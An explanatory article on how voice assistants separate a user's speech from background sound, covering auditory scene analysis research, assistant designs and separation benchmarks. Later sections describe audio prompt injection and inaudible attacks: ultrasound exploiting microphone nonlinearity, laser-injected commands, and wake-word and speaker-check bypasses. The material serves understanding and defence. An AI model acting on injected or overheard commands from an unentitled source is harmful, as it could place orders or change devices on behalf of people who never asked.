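# Auditory Scene Analysis and Unintended Instructions in Ambient Sound

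## The problem and the systems that face it

Auditory scene analysis is the process by which a listener sorts a mixture of sounds into the separate sources that made it. The psychologist Albert Bregman coined the term for human hearing, and engineers have since worked on the same problem for machines. A voice assistant has to solve some version of it, because its microphone picks up the whole room. It also has to work out which of the sounds, if any, is a request for it. If it gets this wrong, it can act on words that nobody meant for it.

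A scene in a kitchen illustrates most of the difficulty. A user asks a voice assistant on the counter to set a timer for ten minutes, and the request reaches the microphone at 65 decibels. At the same moment, a voice in a television advert says "order more coffee" at 55 decibels. Two other people are in the room, and one tells the other to turn off the lights. Music is also playing from a phone.

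### What the microphone records

Sound is a rapid variation in air pressure, and pressures at a single point add. If u, a, l and m stand for the pressures from the user, the advert, the remark about the lights and the music, the microphone measures

x(t) = u(t) + a(t) + l(t) + m(t)

at each time t. The graph of x against time is the waveform, and it is all that one microphone delivers. In an iPhone or an Apple Watch the waveform becomes 16,000 numbers a second, as AppleInsider reported in 2017. Each number is a total with four unknown parts. A reading of 7 might be 5 from one voice and 2 from another, or 9 and −2 (pressure swings below its resting value as well as above it), and the number itself favours neither answer. A device with several microphones gets several totals, whose small differences in timing carry some information about direction, but each is still a total.

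To separate mixed sounds, a listener or a program needs assumptions about their sources. Many of these concern frequency, the number of pressure cycles per second, measured in hertz. A voice produces many frequencies at once, and the pattern changes from one speech sound to the next. A spectrogram shows this pattern as a picture, with time along one axis, frequency along the other, and brightness for the power at each point. To make one, software cuts the waveform into short overlapping slices, typically a few hundredths of a second long, and calculates the power at each frequency in each slice. In the kitchen's spectrogram, a vowel from the user is a stack of roughly parallel bands, the "t" of "timer" is a brief smear at high frequencies, and the advert's voice is a second stack that crosses the first. Many audio models take in a Mel spectrogram, which spaces its bands finely at low frequencies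 and coarsely at high ones, roughly matching how humans perceive pitch.

The picture is easier to read than the waveform, but the sounds in it are still mixed. Where the user and the advert both have power at the same time and frequency, a single point in the picture combines them. The power at that point equals the sum of their separate powers only on average, because the two waves can reinforce or partly cancel each other.

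The decibel is a way of comparing two powers on a logarithmic scale. The difference in decibels between powers P₁ and P₂ is

10 × log₁₀(P₁ / P₂)

and sound levels in air use a fixed reference near the quietest sound that a person can hear. The user is at 65 and the advert at 55, so 10 × log₁₀(P₁ / P₂) = 10, which makes the ratio 10¹, or ten. The user's voice delivers ten times the power of the advert. Power goes with the square of pressure, so the pressure swings are only about 3.2 times as large. Adding the advert to the user's voice lifts the total from 65 to about 65.4 decibels. A sound-level meter would barely move, yet somebody in the kitchen could quite possibly still make out the words about coffee.

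An assistant can't reliably identify its user by following the loudest voice. The levels of 65 decibels for the user and 55 for the television are averages, and the advert may be the loudest sound in the gaps between the user's words. In open air, the level of a voice also drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a user who walks from half a metre away to two metres away falls from 65 to 53, below the television. Reflections from the walls make the drop smaller in a real kitchen, but the television would still be louder than the user if someone turned it up enough.

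### Three designs

In the longest-established design, the assistant waits for a wake word, a fixed phrase signalling that the next words are meant for it. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* describe how this works on a hands-free speaker. The device compares incoming sound with the acoustic pattern of the wake word and by default sends nothing to Amazon until it finds a match. It then streams audio to Amazon's servers, where a more powerful system checks for the wake word again and ends the stream if it finds none. Otherwise, the servers transcribe the request, which helps Alexa interpret it and act on it.

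In an article from the time of iOS 17, Apple describes a longer series of stages for its assistant Siri. A low-power detector runs continuously and discards audio without the trigger phrase. A larger model then re-scores the remaining audio. On personal devices such as the iPhone, a speaker-recognition system next compares the voice with the owner's, and a final stage examines the whole utterance for signs that it was not meant for Siri. Apple wrote in an earlier article on "Hey Siri" that Siri wakes when a score is high enough. If engineers lower that threshold, the owner has to repeat the phrase less often, but Siri wakes more often to phrases that only sound similar.

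A wake word mostly determines when a request begins, but it does not remove the television from the recording that follows. If an advert plays while the user is asking for a timer, the recording contains both, and transcribing it can remove the cues that separate them. If the transcriber writes "set a timer for ten minutes order more coffee", whatever reads that line next cannot use a 10-decibel difference in loudness or a change of voice to tell the request from the advert. The original ChatGPT Voice had the same weakness. It chained three models (speech to text, a language model, text back to speech), and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) acknowledges that information could be lost between them.

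An audio-language model is a language model that takes sound itself as input, not only a transcript. *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design. An encoder turns the waveform or Mel spectrogram into a sequence of numerical vectors or discrete tokens, an adapter converts these into the form the language model uses for text, and the language model produces the answer. Such a model can in principle use the tone of a voice, the identity of the speaker, a slamming door or the music on the phone.

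How much of the sound the model can use depends on what the encoder keeps. Continuous vectors preserve fine acoustic detail, while discrete tokens lose some of it but are closer to text in format. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that early speech tokens preserved what a talker said but lost the talker's identity and intonation. A model with only those tokens might get the words of both the user and the advert but have little information to tell the two apart. Newer schemes keep more. Mimi, the encoder in the speech model Moshi, produces 12.5 frames a second with eight tokens in each, or 100 tokens per second of audio. The first token in each frame carries mostly meaning, and the other seven carry the remaining acoustic detail.

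A system that takes audio input directly may still have to take turns. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode processed sound within a single model but still waited for a small separate model, the turn detector, to signal that the user had finished. Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that guessing too early cuts the user off, while guessing too late makes the reply sluggish. OpenAI notes that because the detection relied on silence, a short pause or some background noise could be mistaken for the end of a turn.

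A full-duplex speech model keeps listening while it speaks. *PACE* (2026), a paper on engineering full-duplex dialogue, contrasts this with the half-duplex arrangement, in which the system closes or ignores the microphone until the next user turn. A full-duplex system must decide whether each new sound during its reply is a real interruption, a short "mm-hm", an echo of its own voice, or noise.

Lu and colleagues trace the idea to telephone systems such as Google Duplex, which Google demonstrated in 2018, and count more than a dozen newer systems that claim the label. They rightly object that the label covers quite different designs. In some systems, an external module stops the speech when it detects an interruption, while in others the model processes the user's audio and its own in parallel. OpenAI's GPT‑Live, which was released in July 2026 and now powers ChatGPT Voice, has no turn detector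 in the audio path. The model receives sound continuously and selects many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool.

In the kitchen, a wake-word assistant opens a brief listening window for each request, but a full-duplex session may stay open for a long time, and the model must ignore every line from the television during that time. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests this as one of eight actions, called "Ignore". To succeed, the model must stay silent through irrelevant speech during the user's turn and leave the content of that speech out of its later answer. A model could meet the first requirement and fail the second, for example by staying silent and then setting a timer for coffee mentioned only in the irrelevant speech.

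### What tools add

An assistant that can only talk will give an odd reply if it mistakes the advert for the user. An assistant with tools, which are functions a model can call to act outside the conversation, could also send a message, buy a product or change a device's settings. Alexa allows voice purchases by default, using the account's standard payment and delivery details. Customers can turn this off or require a spoken confirmation code. The code would stop the coffee advert from placing an order, but other people in the kitchen would hear the customer say it.

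The range of tools is growing. Uberti and Malkani mention that ChatGPT Voice can now control a user's computer and coordinate software agents. Yelp uses GPT‑Live‑1 to answer calls about reservations and food orders, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). Systems like these can carry out an instruction such as "Order more coffee."

In the GPT‑Live design, the model that receives the audio can hand reasoning and tool calls to a second model, which may work only in text. In its prompting guide, OpenAI tells developers to define the tools on the second model's side and to have GPT‑Live wait for a result before it states a price or confirms a booking. This sensibly guards against announcing an order that never went through, but it doesn't establish who asked for the coffee. If the second model receives only text, it cannot check the audio,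 so the first model has to judge whose words they were.

### Accidents and attacks

An unintended instruction is sound that a system acts on as a command although nobody entitled to instruct it meant it as one. If the assistant orders coffee because of the advert, it has acted on an unintended instruction. If it sets the timer for fifty minutes instead of ten, it has misheard a real instruction, which is a different fault. Ignoring the user altogether is the opposite error, and it matters because an assistant could avoid every unintended instruction by never responding to anything.

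Some unintended instructions are accidents. Amazon uses the term "false wake" for cases such as somebody on the radio saying "Alexa", and warns that Alexa may also take a remark to another person in the room as a follow-up request. Others are attacks, in which somebody produces or alters a sound to make the system act on it. An accident and an attack can have the same waveform. An order triggered by the line "order more coffee" in an advertisement, played at 55 decibels, is an accident if the advertiser wrote the line for human viewers but an attack if the advertiser hoped to set off assistants.

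Researchers can estimate how often accidents happen by running devices among ordinary household sound. But an attacker looks for sounds that work, including sounds that people cannot hear or do not recognise as speech, so a low accident rate is weak evidence of resistance to attack.

The security literature calls the underlying confusion "prompt injection". Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, distinguish direct prompt injection, in which the attacker is the user and controls the whole input, from indirect prompt injection, in which a third party can alter only the material the model is processing. The kitchen case concerns the indirect form, so "prompt injection" alone will refer to text or sound from a third party that a model treats as an instruction from its user. Chen and colleagues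 point out that audio is especially exposed because a single recording can be both data and instruction. A user may ask a model to summarise a recorded meeting, for example, and both the request and the meeting arrive as speech.

The programmer Simon Willison wrote in March 2025 that mixing instructions and data "remains the cardinal sin of LLMs" (large language models). In one example on his page, which involves no attacker, an OpenAI audio model asked to read aloud the question "What is the capital of Italy" would often say "Rome" instead.

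### Five distinctions

A person standing in the kitchen would hardly notice any difficulty. That ease covers at least five separate distinctions:

1. Audible: can a person in the room hear the sound, and recognise it as speech if it is speech?
2. Grouped: which parts of the mixture belong together as one source?
3. Attended: which source is the listener following? Speech from the selected talker is foreground speech, whether or not it is the loudest.
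4. Addressed: does the talker mean the words for the assistant? If so they are addressed speech. Intelligible words that the talker means for somebody else, or for no one, are overheard speech.
5. Entitled to instruct: do this source's words count as commands, or are they only content?

The four sounds come out as follows, supposing that the assistant works as the user would want.

| Sound | Audible | Grouped | Attended | Addressed | Entitled to instruct |
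|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Set a timer" | Yes | One live voice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Order more coffee" | Yes, though the user's voice may cover parts of it | A voice, perhaps with a jingle, from one loudspeaker | No | No, the words are for viewers | No |
| "Turn off the lights" | Yes | A second live voice | Not by the assistant; the other person follows it | No, the words are for that person | Possibly, if the talker lives there |
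| Music | Yes | Singer and instruments from one phone: one source or several | No | No | No |

Every sound in the table is audible, so the first distinction would matter only if someone added an inaudible one. The second distinction is less clear-cut than it looks. When a phone on the counter plays a band's music, the sound comes from one object, but a listener hears several performers.

The remark about the lights shows why the fourth and fifth distinctions need to be kept separate. The talker may have the right to control the lights through the assistant, but did not ask it to. An advert that began with the wake word would be the reverse case, in which the words are addressed to the assistant but the source has no authority over it. Speaker recognition might help with the advert, but it would not help with the remark if the assistant knows the talker's voice, because a recognised user is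 then saying a valid command to somebody else.

The assistant also can't always discard overheard speech. *Duplex-MPE* (2026), a benchmark built on conversations between three or four people and an assistant, notes that speech meant for others can contain information needed for a later answer. If the user asks a minute later why the kitchen has gone dark, the assistant needs the overheard remark to give a useful answer, even though it was right not to obey that remark.

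## Streams: sorting a mixture into sources

An assistant has to register the remark about the lights as a separate voice before it can remember the remark without obeying it. The people in the kitchen have the same task, because each of their ears, like a microphone, receives all the sounds summed into one pressure wave. They still hear the user, the advert, the other talker and the music as distinct streams. A stream is a set of sounds that a listener hears as coming from one source over time.

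Bregman (2008), in *Auditory Scene Analysis*, distinguishes streams from physical sources. A source is an object or process that vibrates and sends out sound, while a stream is the listener's mental representation of a source. The two usually correspond, but Siedenburg, Hake and colleagues (2026), in *Auditory scene analysis in music*, give examples in which they don't. When Pablo Casals plays a Bach suite on a single cello, rapid leaps between high and low notes lead listeners to hear three streams. In a Miles Davis recording, a trumpet and two saxophones blend so closely that listeners hear one stream.

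Mistakes in grouping can change the words a listener hears. Bregman points out that syllables from two voices might join into one word. In the kitchen, a listener who attached the user's "timer" to the other person's "turn off the" would hear "turn off the timer", a command that neither person gave.

### Primitive grouping and schemas

Bregman's theory explains the sorting with two kinds of process. Primitive grouping relies on regularities that hold for nearly all sounds, whatever they mean, while schema-based grouping relies on patterns the listener has learned, such as words, tunes and familiar voices.

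One of the regularities is common onset. The parts of a single sound tend to start and stop together, and unrelated sounds rarely do, so listeners fuse components that begin at the same moment. Even a small difference in timing can prevent this. *On the Perceptual Organization of Speech* (Remez, Rubin and colleagues, 1994) reviews an experiment in which a component that started 35 milliseconds early was enough to break up a group of three related tones.

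Harmonic relation is another strong cue. A vowel consists of components at whole-number multiples of one fundamental frequency. Components at 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 hertz fuse into one rich sound with the pitch of the lowest component. Bregman explains in his essay *Is ASA innate?* that if an experimenter gradually raises the 300-hertz component to 345, listeners increasingly hear it as a separate tone. Siedenburg and colleagues put the limit of tolerance for mistuning at about 4%, which would be 312 hertz here.

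This cue can help separate two voices with different pitches. If the user speaks at a fundamental of 200 hertz and the advert at 120, most of their harmonics fall into two distinct series. But 600 hertz is both the third harmonic of the user's voice and the fifth harmonic of the advert's, so assigning the energy there to one voice requires another cue.

Listeners tend to group successive sounds that are close in frequency, come from the same place, or change smoothly from one to the next. Bregman and Dannenbring (1973), in *The effect of continuity on auditory stream segregation*, tested smooth change by rapidly alternating high and low tones. The sequence split into separate streams most readily when the tones changed abruptly and least readily when a glide in frequency connected them. Speech contains partial glides, which may help listeners hear a voice as one stream.

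Location is a strong cue for linking successive sounds, but Bregman reports that it is a weak cue for separating simultaneous ones unless other cues support it. A plausible reason is that location is often unreliable. Sound travels around corners, and a single loudspeaker puts the advert's voice and its jingle in the same place.

The other cues sometimes fail too. A yodeller's pitch jumps, footsteps have no harmonics, and echoes blur onsets. Bregman compares the process to a vote, in which cues can support or outweigh each other.

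At least some primitive grouping is present from birth. István Winkler and colleagues recorded the brain responses of sleeping infants two to five days old. They played high tones at a steady loudness, with an occasional louder one, and filled the gaps with low tones of varying loudness. The infants' brains reacted to the louder high tone, which would not have stood out unless they had grouped the high tones separately from the low ones. *Evidence for temporal-coherence-based segregation of complex auditory scenes* extends the work on newborns to another primitive cue, the tendency of the parts of a sound to fluctuate together. Starlings, like people, separate alternating tones more as the frequency gap grows.

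Schemas work on narrower patterns. An adult has many, since every known word counts as one. They help a listener follow a familiar voice in a crowd, and they may explain why one's own name seems to stand out from other people's talk.

### When one stream becomes two

The classic evidence for primitive grouping comes from fast loops of pure tones. In *Primary Auditory Stream Segregation and Perception of Order in Rapid Sequences*, Bregman and Campbell (1971) spliced together six 100-millisecond tones, three high (2,500, 2,000 and 1,600 hertz) and three low (550, 430 and 350 hertz). Thirty-two students listened to the loops for as long as they wished, singing along or beating time if they liked, and wrote down the order of the tones.

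The experimenters scored each answer by checking, for every set of three tones, whether the student had put them in the right order around the loop. Guessing would be right half the time. When high and low tones alternated, students correctly ordered 73% of the sets that lay within one range and 60% of those that spanned both. In 59% of all answers, students placed the three high tones together and the three low tones together, although none of the loops had that order.

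In a second experiment, listeners did not have to name the tones. Twenty-one students heard a loop of three tones with silent gaps, then a full loop of six, and judged whether the three tones had kept their order and timing. On a scale where 1 is perfect discrimination and 0 is chance, they averaged 0.73 and 0.79 in the two conditions with all three tones from one range. When the tones came from both ranges, the averages fell to 0.19 and 0.12. Some of that remaining success came from listening only to the rhythm of the two tones that shared a range. In conditions where this strategy could not work, the averages were −0.04 and −0.01.

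The tones were equally fast in all conditions, so speed alone can't explain the failure. The students could put sounds in order within a stream but not across two streams.

Bregman and Campbell kept the speed and frequencies fixed in these experiments. Earlier work had suggested that both matter. George Miller and George Heise found in 1950 that listeners could hear two alternating 100-millisecond tones as separate streams when their frequencies differed by only 15%, such as 1,000 and 1,150 hertz.

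Leo van Noorden mapped the effect more fully in 1975. He played a repeating pattern of low tone, high tone, low tone, pause. When the tones are slow or close in frequency, listeners hear one stream with a galloping rhythm. As the tones get faster or further apart in frequency, the gallop disappears, and listeners hear two evenly spaced streams, with the low tones repeating twice as often as the high ones.

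The point at which this happens also depends on what the listener is trying to hear. Bregman, in *Auditory Scene Analysis*, an encyclopedia article that shares its title with his 2008 chapter, describes two boundaries in van Noorden's data:

- Above the temporal coherence boundary, the frequency gap is so wide that listeners hear two streams even if they try to hold the tones together. This boundary depends strongly on speed: the faster the tones, the smaller the gap that forces a split.
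- Below the fission boundary, the gap is so narrow that listeners hear one stream even if they try to hear two. Speed makes very little difference here.

Between the boundaries, listeners can hear the tones as one stream or two. Bregman infers two mechanisms from the different shapes of the two curves. Primitive grouping separates the tones at high speeds even when the listener tries to hear them together, while attention can pick out the high or the low tones whenever the listener can tell them apart.

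Splitting also takes time. Listeners usually hear a single stream at first. The tendency to split builds up as the pattern repeats and fades during silence. In one explanation Bregman describes, one source is the default assumption, and repeated tones in two separate ranges gradually add evidence for two.

### Who owns the energy

A piece of sound normally counts towards only one stream at a time, a principle that Bregman calls exclusive allocation. He illustrates this with a loop of four tones, A, B, X and Y. If X and Y are far from A and B in frequency, A and B form a stream. If X moves close to A and Y moves close to B, A joins X and B joins Y. The listener no longer hears A and B as a unit, although neither tone has changed. Bregman and Rudnicky, in *Auditory Segregation*, found that even a stream the listener is trying to ignore can capture tones, which suggests that the ignored sounds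 have some organisation of their own.

Capture can also alter speech. Remez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Christopher Darwin and Roy Gardner mistuned one harmonic of an artificial vowel by 8%. Listeners heard that harmonic as a separate tone, and the vowel sounded different because the harmonic's energy no longer contributed to it.

The old-plus-new heuristic separates sounds that overlap in time. When a sound suddenly becomes stronger or more complex, the auditory system checks whether the earlier components are still present. If they are, it treats them as continuing and assigns whatever is left over to a new sound. Suppose an extractor fan produces 50 decibels in some frequency band, and the level rises to 53 when the user starts to speak. A rise of 3 decibels doubles the power, so subtracting the fan leaves about 50 decibels for the voice. The moment the voice enters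 is especially informative because the listener can compare the sound just before it with the sound just after.

The same reasoning can produce the continuity illusion. If a loud burst of noise fills a gap in a tone, listeners often hear the tone continue through the noise. The burst has enough energy near the tone's frequency to mask the tone even if it were still playing (energetic masking), so nothing in the sound shows that the tone stopped. In experiments that Remez and colleagues review, gliding tones seemed continuous across noise bursts of up to 500 milliseconds, but only across silences of up to 20 milliseconds.

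Similarly, when an experimenter replaces a short piece of a recorded word with another sound, listeners often hear the word as complete. They can seem unable to tell the altered recording from an intact one with the same sound laid over it. A person's report of what was said is therefore an imperfect record of the waveform, which complicates any comparison with a machine's transcript.

### The objection from sine-wave speech

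Ordinary speech breaks many of the primitive rules. "The steady drip is worse than a drenching rain" contains hisses, hums, bursts and silences that differ in frequency and don't start together. Remez and colleagues calculate that grouping by similarity of sound and frequency would split this sentence into ten streams, yet listeners hear one talker. The shared pulsing of the vocal cords could explain why listeners group the voiced parts together, but not why they include several of the noisy parts.

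Sine-wave speech removes even the shared pulsing. Remez and colleagues made it by replacing each formant of a recorded sentence with a pure tone that followed the formant's changing frequency and strength. A formant is a resonance of the vocal tract, visible in a spectrogram as a moving band. The resulting three or four tones were also not harmonics of a common fundamental, and they moved in different ways.

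In earlier work by the same group, listeners who did not know they were hearing synthesised speech described the tones as radio interference, electronic sounds or birds tweeting. When told to expect a strangely synthesised sentence, people could often make out the words.

In the 1994 experiments, four groups of 15 listeners transcribed ten sentences, and the score was the share of syllables they got right.

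| What listeners heard | Syllables correct |
|---|---|
| All tones in both ears | 69% |
| Second-formant tone in one ear, the others in the opposite ear | 49% |
| All tones except the second-formant tone | 18% |
| Second-formant tone alone | 2% |

The 49% score is the key result. The tones in each ear were nearly useless on their own, so listeners must have combined them across the two ears, without help from location or from interactions within one ear. When the second-formant tone ran backwards in a further test, the score was again only 18%, which ruled out the possibility that any sound in the opposite ear would prompt listeners to fill in the missing speech.

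These figures come from people who are fairly good at the task. Remez and colleagues tested 99 listeners to get their four groups of 15 and dropped those who ignored the instructions or failed to transcribe some practice sentences at the end. The comparisons between groups are still informative, but 69% is not an estimate for the general public.

Bregman answers that when primitive grouping divides sound into the wrong streams, schemas, such as knowledge of speech, can correct the division. Remez and colleagues object that this makes the theory almost impossible to refute, since its defenders can credit primitive grouping when it accounts for what listeners hear and schemas when it doesn't. They also doubt that schemas could correct grouping this way. A detailed memory of a sound fades within about 200 milliseconds, which leaves little time to regroup it. Infants of three or four months already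 combine dissimilar parts of speech sounds, which seems too early for them to have learned the necessary schemas. And sine-wave speech hardly resembles the speech from which anybody could have learned a schema.

The complaint about testability seems fair. The argument from infants is weaker, because Bregman allows in his encyclopedia article that schemas may be partly or wholly innate. That concession narrows the dispute. Both sides accept that listeners use patterns particular to speech, and they disagree mainly about whether listeners do so after primitive grouping or independently of it.

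Primitive grouping can also operate while somebody understands sine-wave speech. Listeners still hear several whistles changing in pitch, as the primitive rules predict, and they hear the sentence too. Remez, Pardo and colleagues, in *On the Bistability of Sine Wave Analogues of Speech*, had people attend to a single tone and to the whole word at once, and concluded that the two kinds of perception are independent. This is a problem for exclusive allocation, because one tone contributes to both a whistle and a word. But primitive grouping may still determine how many sources people hear, even if it doesn't determine which words they understand.

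Another reply is that the transcription tests used one sentence at a time in an otherwise quiet setting. They show that listeners can hear a voice as a single source without the usual cues, but not that listeners can do without those cues when two people talk at once, which is when the cues are most needed.

### From grouping cues to masks

Engineers took up Bregman's ideas in a field called computational auditory scene analysis. *DeepASA* (2025), a paper on a newer neural network, lists the cues that this research tried to reproduce: pitch, onsets and offsets, and differences in level and arrival time between the two ears. Bregman writes in an encyclopedia article that most models in this field concentrated on location and harmonic structure.

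After grouping the sound, a program must extract one source from the recording. Researchers have often used the ideal binary mask as a standard for this step. The mask divides the spectrogram into cells, each covering a narrow frequency band for a short time. It keeps a cell (1) if the wanted sound is stronger there than everything else, and deletes it (0) otherwise.

For example, the user's speech might overlap with the television in four cells. The levels are in decibels, and the mixture column shows the sum of the two powers.

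| Cell | Speech | Television | Speech minus television | Mixture | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | +10 | 60.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 40 | 50 | −10 | 50.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 55 | 45 | +10 | 55.4 | 1 |
| 4 | 30 | 50 | −20 | 50.0 | 0 |

The mask keeps cells 1 and 3. Across all four cells, the speech has about four times the power of the television, an advantage of 6 decibels. In the two cells the mask keeps, the speech has ten times the power, an advantage of 10 decibels, because the mask removes about 60% of the television's power but less than 1% of the speech's.

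The result still contains the television's share of cells 1 and 3, and if a quiet consonant fell in cell 2, the mask would delete it. A binary mask assigns each cell entirely to one source. This resembles exclusive allocation, but it is cruder than the old-plus-new heuristic, which can divide the energy within a frequency band between an old sound and a new one.

The mask is "ideal" because calculating it requires the speech and the television as separate recordings. A device in a kitchen has only the mixture column, so it has to estimate the mask. The figure of 50.4 in cell 2 does not by itself show that most of the power came from the television.

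Even a perfect mask does not show which sound the assistant should listen to, because someone had to choose the speech as the wanted sound before making the comparison. If the television were the wanted sound, the same rule would give a mask of 0, 1, 0, 1, which would extract the advert.

### Learned separation

Newer systems learn to separate sounds from examples, without hand-written grouping rules. In the usual method, permutation invariant training, engineers mix isolated recordings of two voices and train a neural network to recover them. If u and a are the true signals of the user and the advert, o₁ and o₂ are the network's two outputs, and E measures the error between two signals, the quantity to minimise is

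min [ E(o₁, u) + E(o₂, a), E(o₁, a) + E(o₂, u) ]

The formula scores both pairings of outputs with voices and counts only the better score. The network therefore gets the same score whether the user's voice comes out first or second. This solves a practical problem in training, but it also means that the order of the outputs doesn't indicate which voice is the user's. A separator could produce clean recordings of "set a timer for ten minutes" and "order more coffee", and the assistant would still have to choose between them.

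Isolated recordings of everyday sounds are hard to obtain. Mixture invariant training needs only existing mixtures, which it adds together in pairs. The network splits each sum into several parts, and training rewards it if those parts can be recombined into the two original mixtures. *Semantic Sound Separation with Latent Mixture Invariant Training* (2026) applies this method to the vectors that represent sounds, so the network learns to separate a mixture's meaning-related features without rebuilding each waveform.

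Trained models may learn to use much the same cues as people. Siedenburg and colleagues take the success of models trained on scene-analysis tasks as a sign that grouping principles are heuristics that can be learned from regularities in everyday sound.

### How well separation works

Models do very well on the standard test, WSJ0-2mix, which mixes clean recordings of two people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*. *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities* (2026) reports that a model called MossFormer2 improves the ratio of wanted to unwanted signal by 24.1 decibels on this test. If both voices start equally loud, the remaining error has about 1/250 of the power of the wanted voice.

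Separation also helps software recognise words. *Sommelier* (2026), which prepares recorded conversations for training full-duplex models, tested speech recognition on two talkers who overlapped completely at equal levels. Separating the voices first cut the word error rate for the second talker from 44.4% to 13.8%, with a smaller improvement for the first.

Some results also hold in real rooms. *Predictive-Generative Drift Decomposition for Speech Enhancement and Separation* (2026) used 330 recordings of two people reading aloud at once in meeting rooms. After separation, speech-recognition software got 8.92% of the words wrong. An extra processing step made the voices sound better by three automatic measures but raised the word error rate slightly, to 9.36%, so a cleaner-sounding voice is not necessarily easier to transcribe.

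Conversation is much harder. In *SLT 2026 REAL-TSE Challenge*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran a competition on Mandarin and English conversations, some recorded in cafés, homes and cars. Each system received a recording of several people and a sample of one person's voice, and had to extract that person's speech. The organisers' baseline systems, trained only on artificial mixtures of read English, had error rates of 65% to 77%, counted in words for English and characters for Mandarin.

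The organisers describe these baselines as lower bounds, and the best of the 24 valid entries did substantially better. The top three teams all trained on real recordings, and the leading entries used networks similar to the baselines', so artificial training data seems to account for a good part of the gap. The 9% from the meeting rooms is not directly comparable, because the languages, systems and scoring differ, but people reading steadily from fixed positions are clearly an easier case than people in conversation.

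The competition also showed how misleading automatic scores can be. One team added small distortions to its output that raised its scores for voice similarity and sound quality without improving the extraction, and the organisers disqualified the entry.

Speech separators also suit a kitchen poorly because, as *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities* notes, developers optimise them to split talkers from each other, not to split speech from the varied sounds of a home. A system that scores very well at separating two readers may still struggle with the advert's jingle or a running tap.

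### Do audio models represent sources separately?

An audio-language model could keep the sources apart in its internal vectors without producing a separate recording of each. The evidence for this is mixed and mostly concerns encoders and specialised networks.

*SepRQ* (2026) tested how much different encoders help a speech separator. With three simultaneous talkers, features from WavLM, a general-purpose speech encoder, helped hardly more than using no pretrained features. The separator did 4.1 decibels better with an encoder trained specifically to separate three-talker mixtures than with the basic version of WavLM. General training on speech evidently doesn't guarantee features that are useful for separating several talkers.

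Kwon, Lee and Choi (2026), in *Hear Every Sound Object*, examined networks built for scene analysis that process the whole mixture together and divide it into sources only at the last layer. Some sources came out much worse than others, and the gap in how well the network represented them widened in the deeper layers. Kwon and colleagues instead split the sources earlier and let the resulting features exchange information. With this change, their network outperformed earlier multi-stage designs on a benchmark for detecting and locating sounds.

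In *Do Audio Representations Compose Additively?*, Xue, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked whether an encoder's vector for a scene is roughly the sum of one vector for each source. If so, adding the vectors for "speech" and "music" learned from other scenes should predict the average vector for scenes containing both. They tested CLAP, which learns to match sounds with text, and two speech encoders, HuBERT and Wav2Vec2. For each encoder, they held back about a fifth of the sound combinations and checked how often the correct combination's vector was among the five closest to the predicted one.

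CLAP succeeded 57% of the time on the larger dataset, compared with 52% for a simpler method that borrowed vectors from combinations with similar labels. HuBERT and Wav2Vec2 scored 8% and 7%, below the simpler method's 14% and 11%, respectively. CLAP's vectors therefore seem to be partly additive, though its lead on this measure is modest. The evidence that the speech encoders' vectors are additive is weak.

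Additive vectors would not be enough for the kitchen example, because the labels in this test are kinds of sound, and the user and the voice in the advert would both count as speech. A model could register that speech and music are present without tracking which talker said which words. There seem to be no direct tests of this in conversational audio-language models yet.

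## Inaudible commands: ultrasound and the microphone

Since 2017, researchers have studied a group of attacks in which a device records a spoken command although the people beside it hear nothing. These attacks violate two assumptions of the previous section, that people can hear the sounds and that a microphone simply adds up the pressures that reach it.

A sound is audible if it is loud enough to notice and its frequency is within the range of human hearing, conventionally 20 to 20,000 hertz. Ultrasound is above that range and infrasound is below it. The upper limit varies between people. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, avoided the band from 18,000 to 20,000 hertz because children can hear it, so a sound that no adult notices may still be audible to a child.

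Researchers have occasionally tested whether listeners can hear these attacks. Ning, He and colleagues (2025), in *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials*, asked 42 volunteers aged 8 to 30 to listen for their attack in a very quiet room. A few people with sensitive hearing noticed faint or indistinct sounds, but only within half a metre of the equipment.

### Sound in the air and signal in the recording

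An ideal microphone is linear: its output is proportional to the pressure, so the recording contains only frequencies that were in the air. Real microphones and their amplifiers depart from this slightly. A simple description of the output y for a pressure x is

y = x + b·x²

where b is a small number. Suppose that x consists of two pure tones of equal strength, with frequencies f₁ and f₂. Squaring x multiplies the tones together, and by a standard identity

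2 cos(2πf₁t) · cos(2πf₂t) = cos(2π(f₁ + f₂)t) + cos(2π(f₁ − f₂)t)

The output therefore contains two new tones, one at the sum of the frequencies and one at their difference. With tones at 3,000 and 3,400 hertz, the difference tone is at 400 hertz. If each input tone has strength 1 and b is 0.01, the difference tone has strength 0.01, which is 40 decibels weaker than either input tone.

Two tones too high for people to hear can differ in frequency by an amount within the range of speech. The microphone then registers this difference frequency, although no sound at that frequency was in the room.

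Filtering out ultrasound does not solve the problem. *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023) explains that most voice-controlled systems remove everything above 20,000 hertz because speech lies much lower. But the filter comes after the parts that create the difference tone, which has an ordinary speech frequency and so passes through. The filter does remove the original ultrasound, which is the clearest evidence of what happened. Software that receives 16,000 audio samples a second could not recover that evidence anyway, because this rate can represent frequencies only up to 8,000 hertz.

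A microphone can register a spoken command without any sound. *SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier attack, Light Commands, in which a laser aimed at a microphone from up to 110 metres away produced the electrical signal of a spoken command. The attack needed expensive equipment and a clear line of sight.

### The 2017 studies

Zhang and colleagues tested DolphinAttack on 16 device models and seven speech-recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now, Alexa, Cortana and Samsung's S Voice. Nearly all of them accepted inaudible commands. An iPhone started a FaceTime call, a phone switched to airplane mode, and an Audi's navigation system responded. Wake words gave no protection because the attack could imitate them. Siri also checked whether the voice matched the owner's, but in a separate test, 35 of 89 synthetic voices woke an iPhone 4s that the researchers had trained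 on a different synthetic voice.

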